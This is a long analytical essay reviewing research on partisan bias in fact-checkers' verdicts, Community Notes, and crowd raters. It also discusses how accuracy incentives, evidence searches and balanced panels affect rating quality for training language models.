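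In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. Compared with true statements, false ones had 88% higher odds of mainly mentioning Democrats and 26.5% lower odds of mainly mentioning Republicans. Because a false statement that mentions a politician is often an attack on them, these figures alone do not establish bias against Democrats. When the researchers accounted for the statements' emotional tone, the false ones leaned pro-Republican on average and the true ones pro-Democratic. They acknowledged that either biased selection or a greater volume of right-wing misinformation could explain the pattern, and that separating the two would probably require a representative sample of all circulating misinformation.

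The pattern could bias a model for or against Democrats. If the model learned that claims naming a Democrat are less likely to be true, it might reject accurate criticism of Democrats as well as accurate praise.

Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, studied tone as well as selection. They gathered roughly 35,000 articles published between 2018 and 2023 by PolitiFact, Snopes and Check Your Fact in the US and by Alt News, Boom and OpIndia in India. Within each country, the organisations wrote about nearly the same leading politicians but often about different claims. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judge whether each article helped, harmed or left balanced the image of each politician it discussed. An organisation's score was:

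score = (positive portrayals − negative portrayals) / all portrayals

A score of 0 means positive and negative portrayals cancel out, and −1 means every portrayal is negative. All six organisations scored below zero, from −0.10 for PolitiFact to −0.28 for Snopes and Alt News. The three American organisations were especially critical of Trump, with scores between −0.48 and −0.61. They were also four to seven times as negative about Republicans as about Democrats.

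These scores measure how articles portray politicians, not whether the portrayal is fair. If Trump says something false and an article correctly debunks it, the article harms his image and lowers the score. Singh and colleagues treat zero as neutral because they expect fact-checkers to "eulogize and criticize political entities equally", but if one politician makes more false statements, equal praise and criticism would require bias in choosing or judging claims. Human reviewers found that about 90% of GPT-3.5's portrayal labels were right, which supports GPT-3.5's reading of the articles but not the choice of zero as neutral.

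The Indian results are more informative than the US ones because the organisations diverged. In the US, all three leaned the same way, which could be because Republicans made more false claims or because the organisations shared a bias. In India, OpIndia was about 34 times as negative about the opposition Congress party as about the ruling BJP. The ratio was 0.8 at Alt News and 0.4 at Boom, so both were somewhat harder on the BJP. All three Indian organisations covered the same politicians over the same years, so differences in the parties' honesty can't explain why the ratios vary so much. At least one organisation must have selected or presented claims in a way that favoured a side, though we can't tell from the scores which came closest to a fair account.

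### A dataset with few true claims

Because fact-checkers prefer to check doubtful claims, they also publish few "true" verdicts. In *Fact-check?*, the overall share was 8%, falling from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median was 1.1%. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no and rated 73.7% of its claims true. This suggests that the share is low elsewhere more because of what fact-checkers choose to publish than because true claims are scarce.

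If a developer used these verdicts to train or test a model, the model could be right 92% of the time by never calling a claim true. It could also learn to be too suspicious of the claims users ask about. When people on the social network X asked its AI assistant, Grok, to verify posts, Grok judged 51.4% of them true, counting only the posts it called either true or false. Grok makes mistakes, but that share is far above the 8% of claims rated true in these verdicts.

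Suppose a model finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up for a true claim as for a false one. The claim then has a 26% chance of being true if 8% of claims are true, and an 81% chance if 51% are. A model that had learned the fact-checkers' mix of verdicts would reject the claim, when the right answer to a user's question was probably yes.

The imbalance also makes party bias harder to detect. A test set of 1,000 such verdicts would contain about 80 true claims, or 40 from each party if they split evenly. If a model wrongly rejected 10% of one party's true claims and 20% of the other's, the developer would expect four errors for the first party and eight for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

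### When people who usually disagree give the verdict

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers rather than professionals write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it helpful, an approach known as bridging. A partisan gap in the displayed notes would therefore be harder to attribute to journalists' politics.

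Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked for such a gap in 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, covering 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. They used two methods to infer each user's party from the accounts that user followed. When those methods disagreed or one was unavailable, they had a language model read the user's recent posts. They kept only users whom at least two of the three methods placed in the same party.

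Of the notes contributors wrote, 60% were on Republicans' posts and 40% on Democrats'. The approval rate was 10.4% for notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% for notes on Democrats'. This resulted in 13,658 approved notes on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The gap appeared in every topic. It was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with approved notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they had written 64%.

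Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans received more notes because they posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more than Republicans, even though the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers also considered whether Democrats might dominate the pool of contributors. Contributors would then propose too many notes on Republicans' posts, but bridging should reject the excess, so the Republican share should be lower among approved notes than among proposed ones. It was higher, at 70% compared with 60%. They concluded that the gap was strong evidence that Republicans shared more misleading content, and that raters' political bias could not explain it.

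The evidence is strong, but it doesn't rule out bias in what contributors chose to flag. Contributors proposed 1.50 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and each of these notes was 1.54 times as likely to win approval. Together these produce the overall ratio of 2.3, but bridging applies only to the approval step.

Bridging can reject bad notes, but it can't supply good notes that nobody wrote. Suppose that supporters of each party wrote 10,000 posts that deserved notes. If contributors wrote good notes on 2,300 of the Republicans' posts and 1,000 of the Democrats', every approved note would be correct, but the ratio of Republican to Democratic posts with notes would still be 2.3.

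The rise from 60% to 70% doesn't settle the question either, since the approval rate depends on the notes as well as the posts. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were approved. If Republican contributors wrote many weak notes on Democrats' posts, bridging would reject them, and the Republican share of approved notes would rise even if the pool of contributors leaned Democratic. Biden's posts alone have little effect, since leaving them out raises the Democrats' approval rate only from 6.78% to about 6.84%. The researchers would need to know who wrote the rejected notes to tell how often Republican contributors did this.

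*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later examined 98,685 posts on which at least five users had requested a note. After adjusting for topic, features of the account, and how misleading GPT-4.1 judged the post to be, the study found that posts by the most Republican-leaning accounts had 11.4% higher odds of getting a note than posts by the most Democratic-leaning ones. A partisan effect of that size among contributors could not explain most of the gap that Renault and colleagues found. However, contributors may be more partisan when choosing among posts that nobody has asked them to check. The study also had party scores for fewer than half of the accounts.

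Contributors are also volunteers. Conservatives who join a fact-checking programme may be more willing than other conservatives to fault their own side. If so, a note could win approval from contributors on both sides without persuading both sides of the public. Liberal contributors may be unusual in the same way, so it's unclear which party this would hurt.

The check on posting volume has limits too. It counted all posts, including those few people saw, while notes tend to go to posts that attract attention. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they could have drawn more notes without being less accurate. The check also used only one of the methods for inferring party, and with that method alone the gap in approved notes was 1.7 rather than 2.3.

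Other evidence of a real difference comes from the links users chose to share, not from posts that someone chose to flag. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* which argued that even-handed rules would lead platforms to punish conservatives more often if conservatives shared more misinformation. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the researchers followed 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 election and found that Trump's supporters shared significantly more links to untrustworthy sites, even when all-Republican panels decided which sites were untrustworthy. Hostility to Republicans is unlikely to explain those panels' ratings. But the panels rated whole sites, so some of the links may have led to true stories.

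PolitiFact's ratings also fit with judgements from outside journalism. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), Mosleh and Rand found that people who followed politicians and other public figures with worse PolitiFact records shared news from lower-quality outlets, as judged by both fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople. Together, these studies make it likely that part of the partisan gap in verdicts reflects a real difference. They don't show how large that part is, and most of them concern ordinary users' posts rather than the politicians' statements in Ostermeier's count.

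### What can an overseer infer from the verdicts?

If raters mark one party's claims false more often than the other's, a developer can't conclude that they are biased. Equal rates don't show that raters are accurate either. Suppose that, of 100 randomly chosen statements from each party, 40 of A's and 20 of B's are false, and a panel marks 30 from each party false. At least 20 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, because the panel has missed at least ten of A's false statements and marked at least ten of B's true ones false. A developer who dismissed raters for marking one party's claims false more often, or told them to mark both parties' claims false equally often, would encourage these errors.

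Error rates are a better guide, and the developer can measure them by taking claims whose truth or falsity is well established and comparing how often raters reject each party's true claims and accept its false ones. The test needs many true claims, which fact-checkers' archives mostly lack, and an answer key that does not depend on people who share the raters' politics. Where few such claims exist, the developer can show different raters the same claim and change only the party of the politician who supposedly made it. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can't come from one party's claims being less accurate, because the claims are identical.

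## How much does a rater's party change the verdict, and what reduces it?

When people choose which posts to judge and can see who wrote them, their party can predict their verdicts far better than the content does. *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found this on Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Democratic contributors were three times as likely to fact-check a tweet from the other party as one from their own, and Republican contributors were 1.5 times as likely, according to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022). When contributors rated one another's notes, both parties strongly preferred notes by their own members.

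| Share rated helpful | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| By Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| By Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Republicans were 57 percentage points less likely than Democrats to find a Democrat's note helpful, and Democrats were 44 points less likely than Republicans to find a Republican's note helpful. A difference in note quality alone can't explain this, because both parties would then have rated the same party's notes higher. Hostility to the note's author may not account for all of it either. Contributors chose which notes to rate, so the two parties may have rated different ones. Contributors also tended to criticise the other party's tweets, so a Democrat who rejected a Republican's note may have been defending a fellow Democrat's tweet.

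The contributors' flags were still often right. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag in 86% of cases. That standard is lenient, since two fact-checkers who each wrongly fault 20% of sound tweets would together fault 36% if their errors were independent. But the result fits Rand's suggestion that the two parties could usefully police each other. A contributor's flags can all be correct even if they were chosen partly by party. For example, a contributor might read 100 misleading tweets from each party and flag 30 from the other party but only 10 from their own. The bias would be in the misleading tweets they didn't flag, 90 from their own party and 70 from the other.

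In RLHF, the developer usually decides what each rater will judge, so raters have little chance to choose what they judge based on party. Their partisanship can still affect how they rate what they are given, so the helpfulness ratings are a closer parallel to RLHF than the flags are.

Political identity also matters in more ordinary labelling work. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) examined labels that people gave to American images and Dutch texts for political science research. Both sets of labels differed significantly with the annotator's gender and political identity. The paper considers three responses: adjusting labels for the annotator's identity, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling each group's labels separately. Weighting suits a developer who wants to know what the public thinks, but on a contested claim it would reproduce the public's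 mistakes along with its views. Adjusting the labels would help only if the developer already knew which group was wrong. Separate models would show that the groups disagree, but not which one is right.

### Why would party change a verdict?

The right remedy depends on the cause. The legal scholar Dan Kahan emphasises motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend conclusions that suit their group. If Kahan is right, the best reasoners may be the most divided, because they are most able to find fault with unwelcome evidence. Showing both sides the same evidence might then do little to reduce their disagreement.

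In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued instead that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they don't stop to think. If so, more reflective people should be better at spotting falsehoods, including ones that flatter their own party, and a prompt to think should help raters on both sides.

Careful, honest raters can also disagree along party lines. Republicans and Democrats trust different news sources, so they may start with different information and reach different verdicts. Better evidence might change their minds, but a bonus for accuracy would not, because each already believes they are right. Raters who engage in expressive responding, giving answers they don't believe, need a reason to be honest rather than better evidence.

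### What payment changes

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate but no new information. If payment shrinks the partisan gap, and people haven't looked up the answers, then missing information can't have caused the part that disappeared. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. They concluded that the apparent gulf in beliefs might be "more illusory than real". They also found that people often recognise when they don't know the answer, so some partisan answers may be guesses that people wouldn't make if they were paid to admit ignorance.

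Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. They asked about unemployment, the federal debt and other economic conditions. They called an error congenial if it suited the respondent's party, as when a Republican understated unemployment, and measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. A bonus of $1 or $2 per correct answer cut bias by 47%, from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1.

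Asking people to be accurate reduced bias about as much as paying them a bonus. In 2008, some respondents got no bonus but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 among those with a bonus and 9.9 among those who got neither. Adding a sentence like this to raters' instructions would cost a developer much less than paying $2 a claim.

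These results don't prove that partisans knew the right answers and hid them, because payment may have led them to reason better rather than to answer more sincerely. Prior and colleagues point out that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might infer that it is high because a Republican is president. If she were paid to be accurate, she might notice that this is a poor rule and try another.

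The respondents who knew most about politics provide some evidence of expressive responding. Without incentives, they gave more biased answers than less knowledgeable respondents, and incentives removed that pattern. One would expect this if knowledgeable partisans often knew the right answer and chose not to give it, though skilled motivated reasoning could produce the same result. Either way, a developer who selects raters for their political knowledge without giving them an incentive to be accurate could end up with a more partisan panel.

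Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, tested whether payment for accuracy reduces partisan bias in judging news headlines. Participants judged 16 headlines, half true and half false, of which eight appealed more to Democrats and eight to Republicans. In the first of four experiments, unpaid participants rated, on average, 1.91 more of their own side's headlines as true than of the other side's. Offering up to $1 for accuracy reduced this difference by 31%, to 1.31. The reduction in the second experiment was 27%. Accuracy improved only slightly in the first experiment, from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0, and participants needed 13 to earn any bonus.

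Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, participants called 38% of these true without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no significant effect on judgments of false headlines, whichever side they favoured. If people who rate AI answers respond in the same way, payment will make them less likely to reject true answers that favour the other party, but they will accept false answers that favour their own about as often as before.

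The effect sizes that Rathje and colleagues report imply that paying both groups narrowed the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals by only about a fifth, from about 1.7 answers to 1.3. They also report that payment closed 52% of the gap, but that figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals, and payment improved liberals' accuracy too.

Adding a second goal can undo some of the benefit of an accuracy bonus. In the second experiment, some participants could earn one bonus for identifying headlines that their own party would like and another for judging which headlines were true. Each participant's score was the number of true headlines they called true minus the number of false headlines they called true. Participants offered both bonuses averaged 2.42, compared with 3.01 for those offered only the accuracy bonus and 2.02 for those offered no bonus. The difference between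 2.42 and 2.02 was not statistically significant. Telling AI raters to choose the reply that users would prefer might similarly distract them from accuracy.

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed Americans about future inflation around the 2024 presidential election. When participants received a flat fee, the gap between the parties was large and reversed when political control changed, much as Gallup's gap on crime did. Accuracy incentives reduced the gap by about 70% in these preliminary results. Some of Gallup's reversal may therefore have been expressive too, although Gallup asked about the past year rather than for a forecast.

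### How much of the gap is sincere?

All these experiments used well-known statistics, published headlines or familiar economic topics. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argued that people may behave differently when a claim is new to them. They wrote 20 short messages about little-known social science findings, reversed the meaning of half of them, and asked liberals and conservatives to judge which were true. Participants who gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake showed 33.5% less partisan bias than those paid a flat fee.

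When the researchers then raised the stakes to $1.50 per message, the gap shrank by only 21.6%. Weak incentives therefore can't explain why most of it remained. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each, or 57% of their bonus.

In a third experiment, Stein and colleagues tested whether participants relied on their politics only when they were unsure. Calling a message false neither earned nor lost any money. In one version, participants gained 50 cents for correctly calling a message true and lost $1.50 for wrongly doing so, which gave anyone who was unsure a good reason to say "false". Bias fell by only 39% on true messages and 44% on false ones, and Stein and colleagues concluded that many participants were confident in their wrong answers. Bullock's finding that people often know when they are ignorant may not apply to claims that fit neatly into a political worldview.

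Payment removed about half the bias on Prior's economic questions, around 30% on Rathje's headlines and between 22% and 34% in Stein's first two experiments. Participants' familiarity with the material could explain these differences, because a bonus can only draw out knowledge people already have. But the experiments also differed in how they recruited participants and measured bias. A language model can produce claims that a rater has never seen, so a developer would be wise to expect results closer to Stein's.

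A sincere answer also doesn't show where the belief came from. People may believe a false claim because they trust an unreliable source, or because they reasoned their way to the answer they wanted. A bonus would do little to change either kind of belief.

### Does looking for evidence help?

If raters sincerely believe something false, they need better information. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested two ways of providing it. They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 374 news-like articles. The workers scored each article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading), under one of three randomly assigned conditions:

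- With no research, they read the article and scored it.
- With individual research, they also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found.
- With collective research, they reviewed up to four links that workers in the individual condition had submitted. These included the most popular links among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

In each condition, 18 liberal, 18 moderate and 18 conservative workers scored every article. To measure partisan disagreement, the researchers correlated the liberals' average scores with the conservatives'. To measure accuracy, they compared the workers' scores with those of four journalists and calculated how many workers were needed to predict one journalist's scores as well as other journalists could.

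| | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political articles in the first collection | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| All articles in the second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
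| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of research brought the verdicts of liberals and conservatives closer together, especially on the political articles in the first of two collections, and brought workers' verdicts closer to the journalists'. Workers who did research earned $1 per article and the others earned 50 cents, and a panel that matched one journalist cost about $4 in every condition. But a panel of 54 or fewer workers matched three journalists only when the workers did individual research.

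Resnick and colleagues explain the results with a simple model:

judgment = truth + group offset + individual noise

The group offset is the average error a group, such as liberal workers, makes on a particular article. It can come from partisanship or limited expertise. Noise is the variation among the group's members. Averaging their scores reduces the noise but not the offset. In the individual research condition, the average scores of two random groups of 18 workers had a correlation of 0.94, but those of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives had a correlation of 0.88. The difference between these correlations reflects systematic disagreement that remained after everyone had searched.

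The model may also explain why collective research increased agreement between the parties but made panels less accurate. Raters who all read the same links may make the same mistakes, whereas those who search separately find different evidence, so more of their errors cancel out. Resnick and colleagues suspect that raters would do best if they searched for themselves and also saw links from people with different politics.

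The improved match with journalists makes it less likely that the two groups agreed more because both had moved towards the same error, unless the journalists made that error too. Liberals' scores were closer to the journalists' than conservatives' scores were, but Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether liberals were more accurate or shared a bias with the journalists.

### When searching makes raters worse

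Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching can also lead people to believe false news. They ran five experiments with popular recent articles and used the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as the answer key. In the first, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true than people who weren't. The increases in the other four ranged from 6.6 to 10.7 points.

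In the second experiment, participants judged an article, searched for information about it and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, compared with only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true and switched to "false or misleading".

In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' Google searches and the results. When participants searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true article. When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable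 results 63% of the time, while searches that used only "famine" never did.

The researchers call these gaps in reliable coverage data voids. A publisher that invents a phrase may be almost alone in using it, so a reader who searches for the phrase mostly finds that publisher and its imitators. Participants with poor search results were more likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who get poor results may differ in other ways.

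Searching online can help people judge other material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, participants were already sceptical, and the videos may have repeated claims that reliable sites had debunked.

Resnick's results and Aslett's may conflict partly because they measured accuracy differently. Searching made Aslett's participants more likely to believe both true and false articles. Belief rose by 7.2 points for true articles and 5.7 points for false ones in the first experiment, and by 15 and 10.7 points in the fifth. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change a correlation, so if searching makes raters trust every article more by a similar amount, Resnick's measure could miss the harm that Aslett found. This can't fully explain the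 conflict, though, because research also led Resnick's workers to agree on the most severe rating, "false or extremely misleading", for more articles.

The raters differed too. Resnick and colleagues excluded raters who failed a quiz about the instructions or got fewer than two of four political questions right, and they required raters to submit a link. In Aslett's fifth experiment, people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for an article's exact headline or address. A tougher entry test may therefore exclude many of the people whom searching would mislead.

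Timing seems less important. Resnick's workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, when fact-checks were more likely to exist. But when Aslett and colleagues repeated their second experiment three to six months after the articles appeared, searching still raised belief in false articles by 6.6 points.

The choice of articles may matter more. Resnick's second collection, which came from a team that included Aslett and Sanderson, consisted of each day's most popular articles from several kinds of news site, many of them low-quality. After raters researched those articles individually, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.83. No experiment has varied the articles, the raters and the measure of accuracy separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

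A developer should therefore be careful about just telling raters to look things up. Links to reliable sources, or advice not to search for a claim in its own words, would address the problem Aslett and colleagues identified. The developer also shouldn't rely on the partisan gap to detect bad searches. Aslett and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of low-quality results depended on whether an article suited the reader's politics. If such results mislead both parties equally, the gap will not change.

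### Hiding the source, training and screening

A developer could also hide information that reminds raters of their party. Prior and colleagues tested the reverse in their 2008 survey by mentioning President Bush in every economic question for a random half of respondents. Among people with no accuracy incentive, the mention seemed to increase bias by almost as much as incentives reduced it in the half who saw no mention, though the evidence for this increase was weak. The mention also roughly halved the effect of the incentives, but that difference could easily have been chance.

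In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues removed the names of news outlets from some headlines. Payment appeared to have less effect on those headlines, as one would expect if names such as "nytimes.com" had been triggering partisan answers that payment then corrected. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to determine whether it was real.

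Hiding the source also deprives careful raters of useful information. Resnick and colleagues cite research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who found that journalists judge an article partly by leaving it to look up its author and publisher. College students and even history professors relied more on the article itself and judged less well as a result. Even with the source hidden, many claims reveal which side they help. Gallup's question about crime mentioned no politician, yet respondents still split by party.

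When raters compare AI answers, it makes sense to hide which company's model wrote each one, since the name could sway them and they don't need it to judge the answer. They do need to see the sources an answer cites so they can check its claims.

Training could teach raters to search more like journalists. In another study that Resnick and colleagues cite, two 75-minute sessions improved students' search methods and reasoning. Practice may also help. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that crowd workers' judgments of truth often matched experts' and, in long-running studies, improved over time. These results suggest that trained and experienced raters will be more accurate, but neither shows that training narrows the gap between parties.

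The effect of screening raters is hard to separate from the effect of the task. In Resnick's study, 41% of the people assigned to the no-research condition passed the entry test, compared with 28% of those assigned to individual research, where the task was more complex. The researchers acknowledge that the individual-research group may have done better partly because it was more diligent or skilled. This is less of a concern for collective research, where 39% passed, almost the same as with no research, but liberals and conservatives still agreed more than they did with no research. Reviewing evidence therefore probably reduces partisan disagreement beyond any effect of screening.

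### Errors in the answer key

Someone has to decide which answers are correct before a developer can pay raters for accuracy or screen them for it. Rathje and colleagues told participants that non-partisan fact-checkers had determined the correct answers. A participant who distrusted fact-checkers could therefore earn more by guessing the fact-checkers' verdict than by giving an honest opinion.

Rathje and colleagues doubt that this explains their whole result. Few participants reported giving answers they didn't believe, and a message about the importance of accuracy, without payment, also made people more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other side. The share they called true rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among those who could earn a bonus. But the message did not significantly reduce overall partisan bias. It also came with a promise of feedback on accuracy,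 which might also have encouraged people to guess what the researchers would count as correct.

The key can also be wrong or out of date. One of Stein's messages described a decline in the number of undocumented migrants, which the researchers acknowledge had been true some years earlier, but the trend had since changed. A participant who knew the latest figures and called the message false would have lost money. The mistake does not affect the study's main result, because Stein and colleagues measured the difference between liberals' and conservatives' answers, which is the same whichever answer the key marks as correct. But such a mistake could affect a model that a developer trains on the answers.

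If the answer key is wrong about 10% of claims, a rater who knows the truth about every claim would earn only 90% of the available bonus by being honest, but could earn all of it by learning to copy the key's mistakes. If those mistakes tend to favour one party, Republican and Democratic raters would both have an incentive to reproduce them. The partisan gap would shrink as the shared error grew, and agreement between opposing raters would no longer be good evidence that they were right.

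Accuracy bonuses are safest for claims that raters from either party can verify, such as whether an official count rose or fell. For other claims, the developer could offer the bonus only if several fact-checkers independently reach the same verdict. Both rules would exclude many ambiguous political claims, so raters would have no bonus for accuracy where partisanship can affect their verdicts most.

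## Can a politically balanced crowd match professional fact-checkers?

A developer who can't remove each rater's partisanship can try to offset it by averaging the verdicts of equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen and colleagues concluded that a small panel like this could match professional fact-checkers, but their main comparison gave the crowd an easier task. When both do the same task, a crowd that reads only headlines does slightly worse than one fact-checker, while a crowd that reads whole articles can match one. Crowds have done worse on new stories from unreliable sites.

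### How the comparison worked

Facebook supplied 796 links that its software had selected because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. Allen and colleagues removed 34 dead links and 299 that made no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then randomly chose 207 of the rest. Facebook classed 109 of these as political.

In February 2020, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of the articles. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. They took an average of 36 seconds per article, which left little time for research. Raters scored each article on seven scales, such as how true, trustworthy and unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged these into one score. They then simulated balanced crowds by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of Democrats'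 and Republicans' scores for each article. The survey asked which party people preferred and offered no neutral option, so everyone counted as a Democrat or a Republican.

Three freelance fact-checkers read the full articles and spent up to half an hour researching each one. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another (0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the others). When they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "not sure", all three gave the same answer for 49% of articles, and their kappa was 0.38. Any two of them therefore matched about 63% of the time, which is similar to the rate between fact-checking organisations. The disagreements don't seem to come from carelessness, because the fact-checkers discussed them during a trial of 20 articles and the researchers found that each side had reasons. Four journalists who later rated the same articles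 agreed only a little more, with an average correlation of 0.67.

Among raters who saw the publisher, the average of eight scores correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below the 0.62 above. With 22 scores, the correlation was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.71), significantly above 0.62. Hiding the publisher lowered the crowd's correlations by 0.03 to 0.06. A crowd of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

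Allen and colleagues worked with Facebook's Community Review team (Nieman Lab, 2020) and acknowledged that Facebook could have sent them unusually easy articles. To check, they analysed an older set of headlines that researchers had chosen. The crowd did substantially better on those, so Facebook's articles were harder than at least some of the usual test material.

### Predicting an average is easier

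The figures of 0.66 and 0.62 measure different things. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of all three fact-checkers, but they compared each fact-checker with one other at a time. An average is easier to predict because the fact-checkers' individual mistakes and habits partly cancel out. A fair comparison would test the crowd against a fourth fact-checker, with both predicting the average of the three.

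Suppose the fact-checkers are interchangeable, so that their scores are equally spread out and any two of them have the same correlation, *r*. If each one's scores have a variance of 1, the average of three has a variance of (1 + 2*r*)/3, and a fourth fact-checker's covariance with that average is *r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

correlation with the average of three = *r* / √((1 + 2*r*) / 3)

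For *r* = 0.62, this is 0.62 / 0.864, or about 0.72. Reversing the conversion gives the crowd's typical correlation with one fact-checker as 0.66 × 0.864, or about 0.57.

| | With one fact-checker | With the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| One fact-checker | 0.62 | about 0.72 |
| Balanced crowd of 22 | about 0.57 | 0.66 |

The fact-checker does better whichever column we use. The supplement to Allen and colleagues' paper supports this. It also scores crowds against single fact-checkers, and Resnick and colleagues point out that even a crowd of 50 did slightly worse than one fact-checker on this measure.

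The calculation assumes that fact-checkers are interchangeable, but these three were not. Their pairwise correlations averaged 0.62 but ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so two of them must have agreed closely while the third agreed much less with either. A newcomer who correlated at only 0.53 with all three would have scored about 0.61 against their average, which is below the crowd's 0.66. The four journalists are a better guide to how a typical newcomer would score. Their average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, which implies about 0.70 for one journalist. That is above the crowd's score but within its confidence interval. The crowd probably fell slightly short of a typical professional.

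More raters would not have closed the gap between the crowd and the fact-checkers, because the crowd's performance mostly levelled off by about 26 scores. The remaining gap came from errors that the raters shared, or from information that a headline doesn't contain.

Allen and colleagues found that the crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally on political and non-political news, and concluded that it did especially well on politics, where the fact-checkers agreed less with one another. The corrected benchmark is about 0.67 for political articles and 0.77 for the others. If the crowd scored around 0.66 on both, it was almost as good as a fourth fact-checker on politics and clearly worse on other news. It came closer on politics only because the fact-checkers were worse at predicting one another there.

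### Reading the article

Resnick and colleagues had other Mechanical Turk workers judge the same Facebook articles, and scored crowds and professionals on how well each predicted the judgment of one held-out professional. Using Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers as the standard, they found that between five and six raters predicted as well as one fact-checker. These raters did no research, but they could open the full article and had passed an entry test. Either difference could explain why they did better than the headline readers.

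Fifty-four raters who read the article but did not search for evidence could not match two fact-checkers. When raters also had to search for evidence, about 16 were enough. On this evidence, a developer who would accept one fact-checker's verdict could reasonably accept that of ten people who have read the article, but one who wants the reliability of several fact-checkers needs raters who also search for evidence.

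Research helped less on the 109 political articles. It brought liberals and conservatives closer together but hardly moved them towards the journalists. One rater's correlation with one journalist rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. A developer who saw only the narrower partisan gap might wrongly conclude that the verdicts had become more accurate.

### True or not true?

Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd could separate true articles from the rest, counting an article as true if that was the fact-checkers' most common rating. For a crowd of 26 that saw the publisher, the AUC was 0.86, meaning the crowd rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article from the rest 86% of the time. Without the publisher, the AUC was 0.83.

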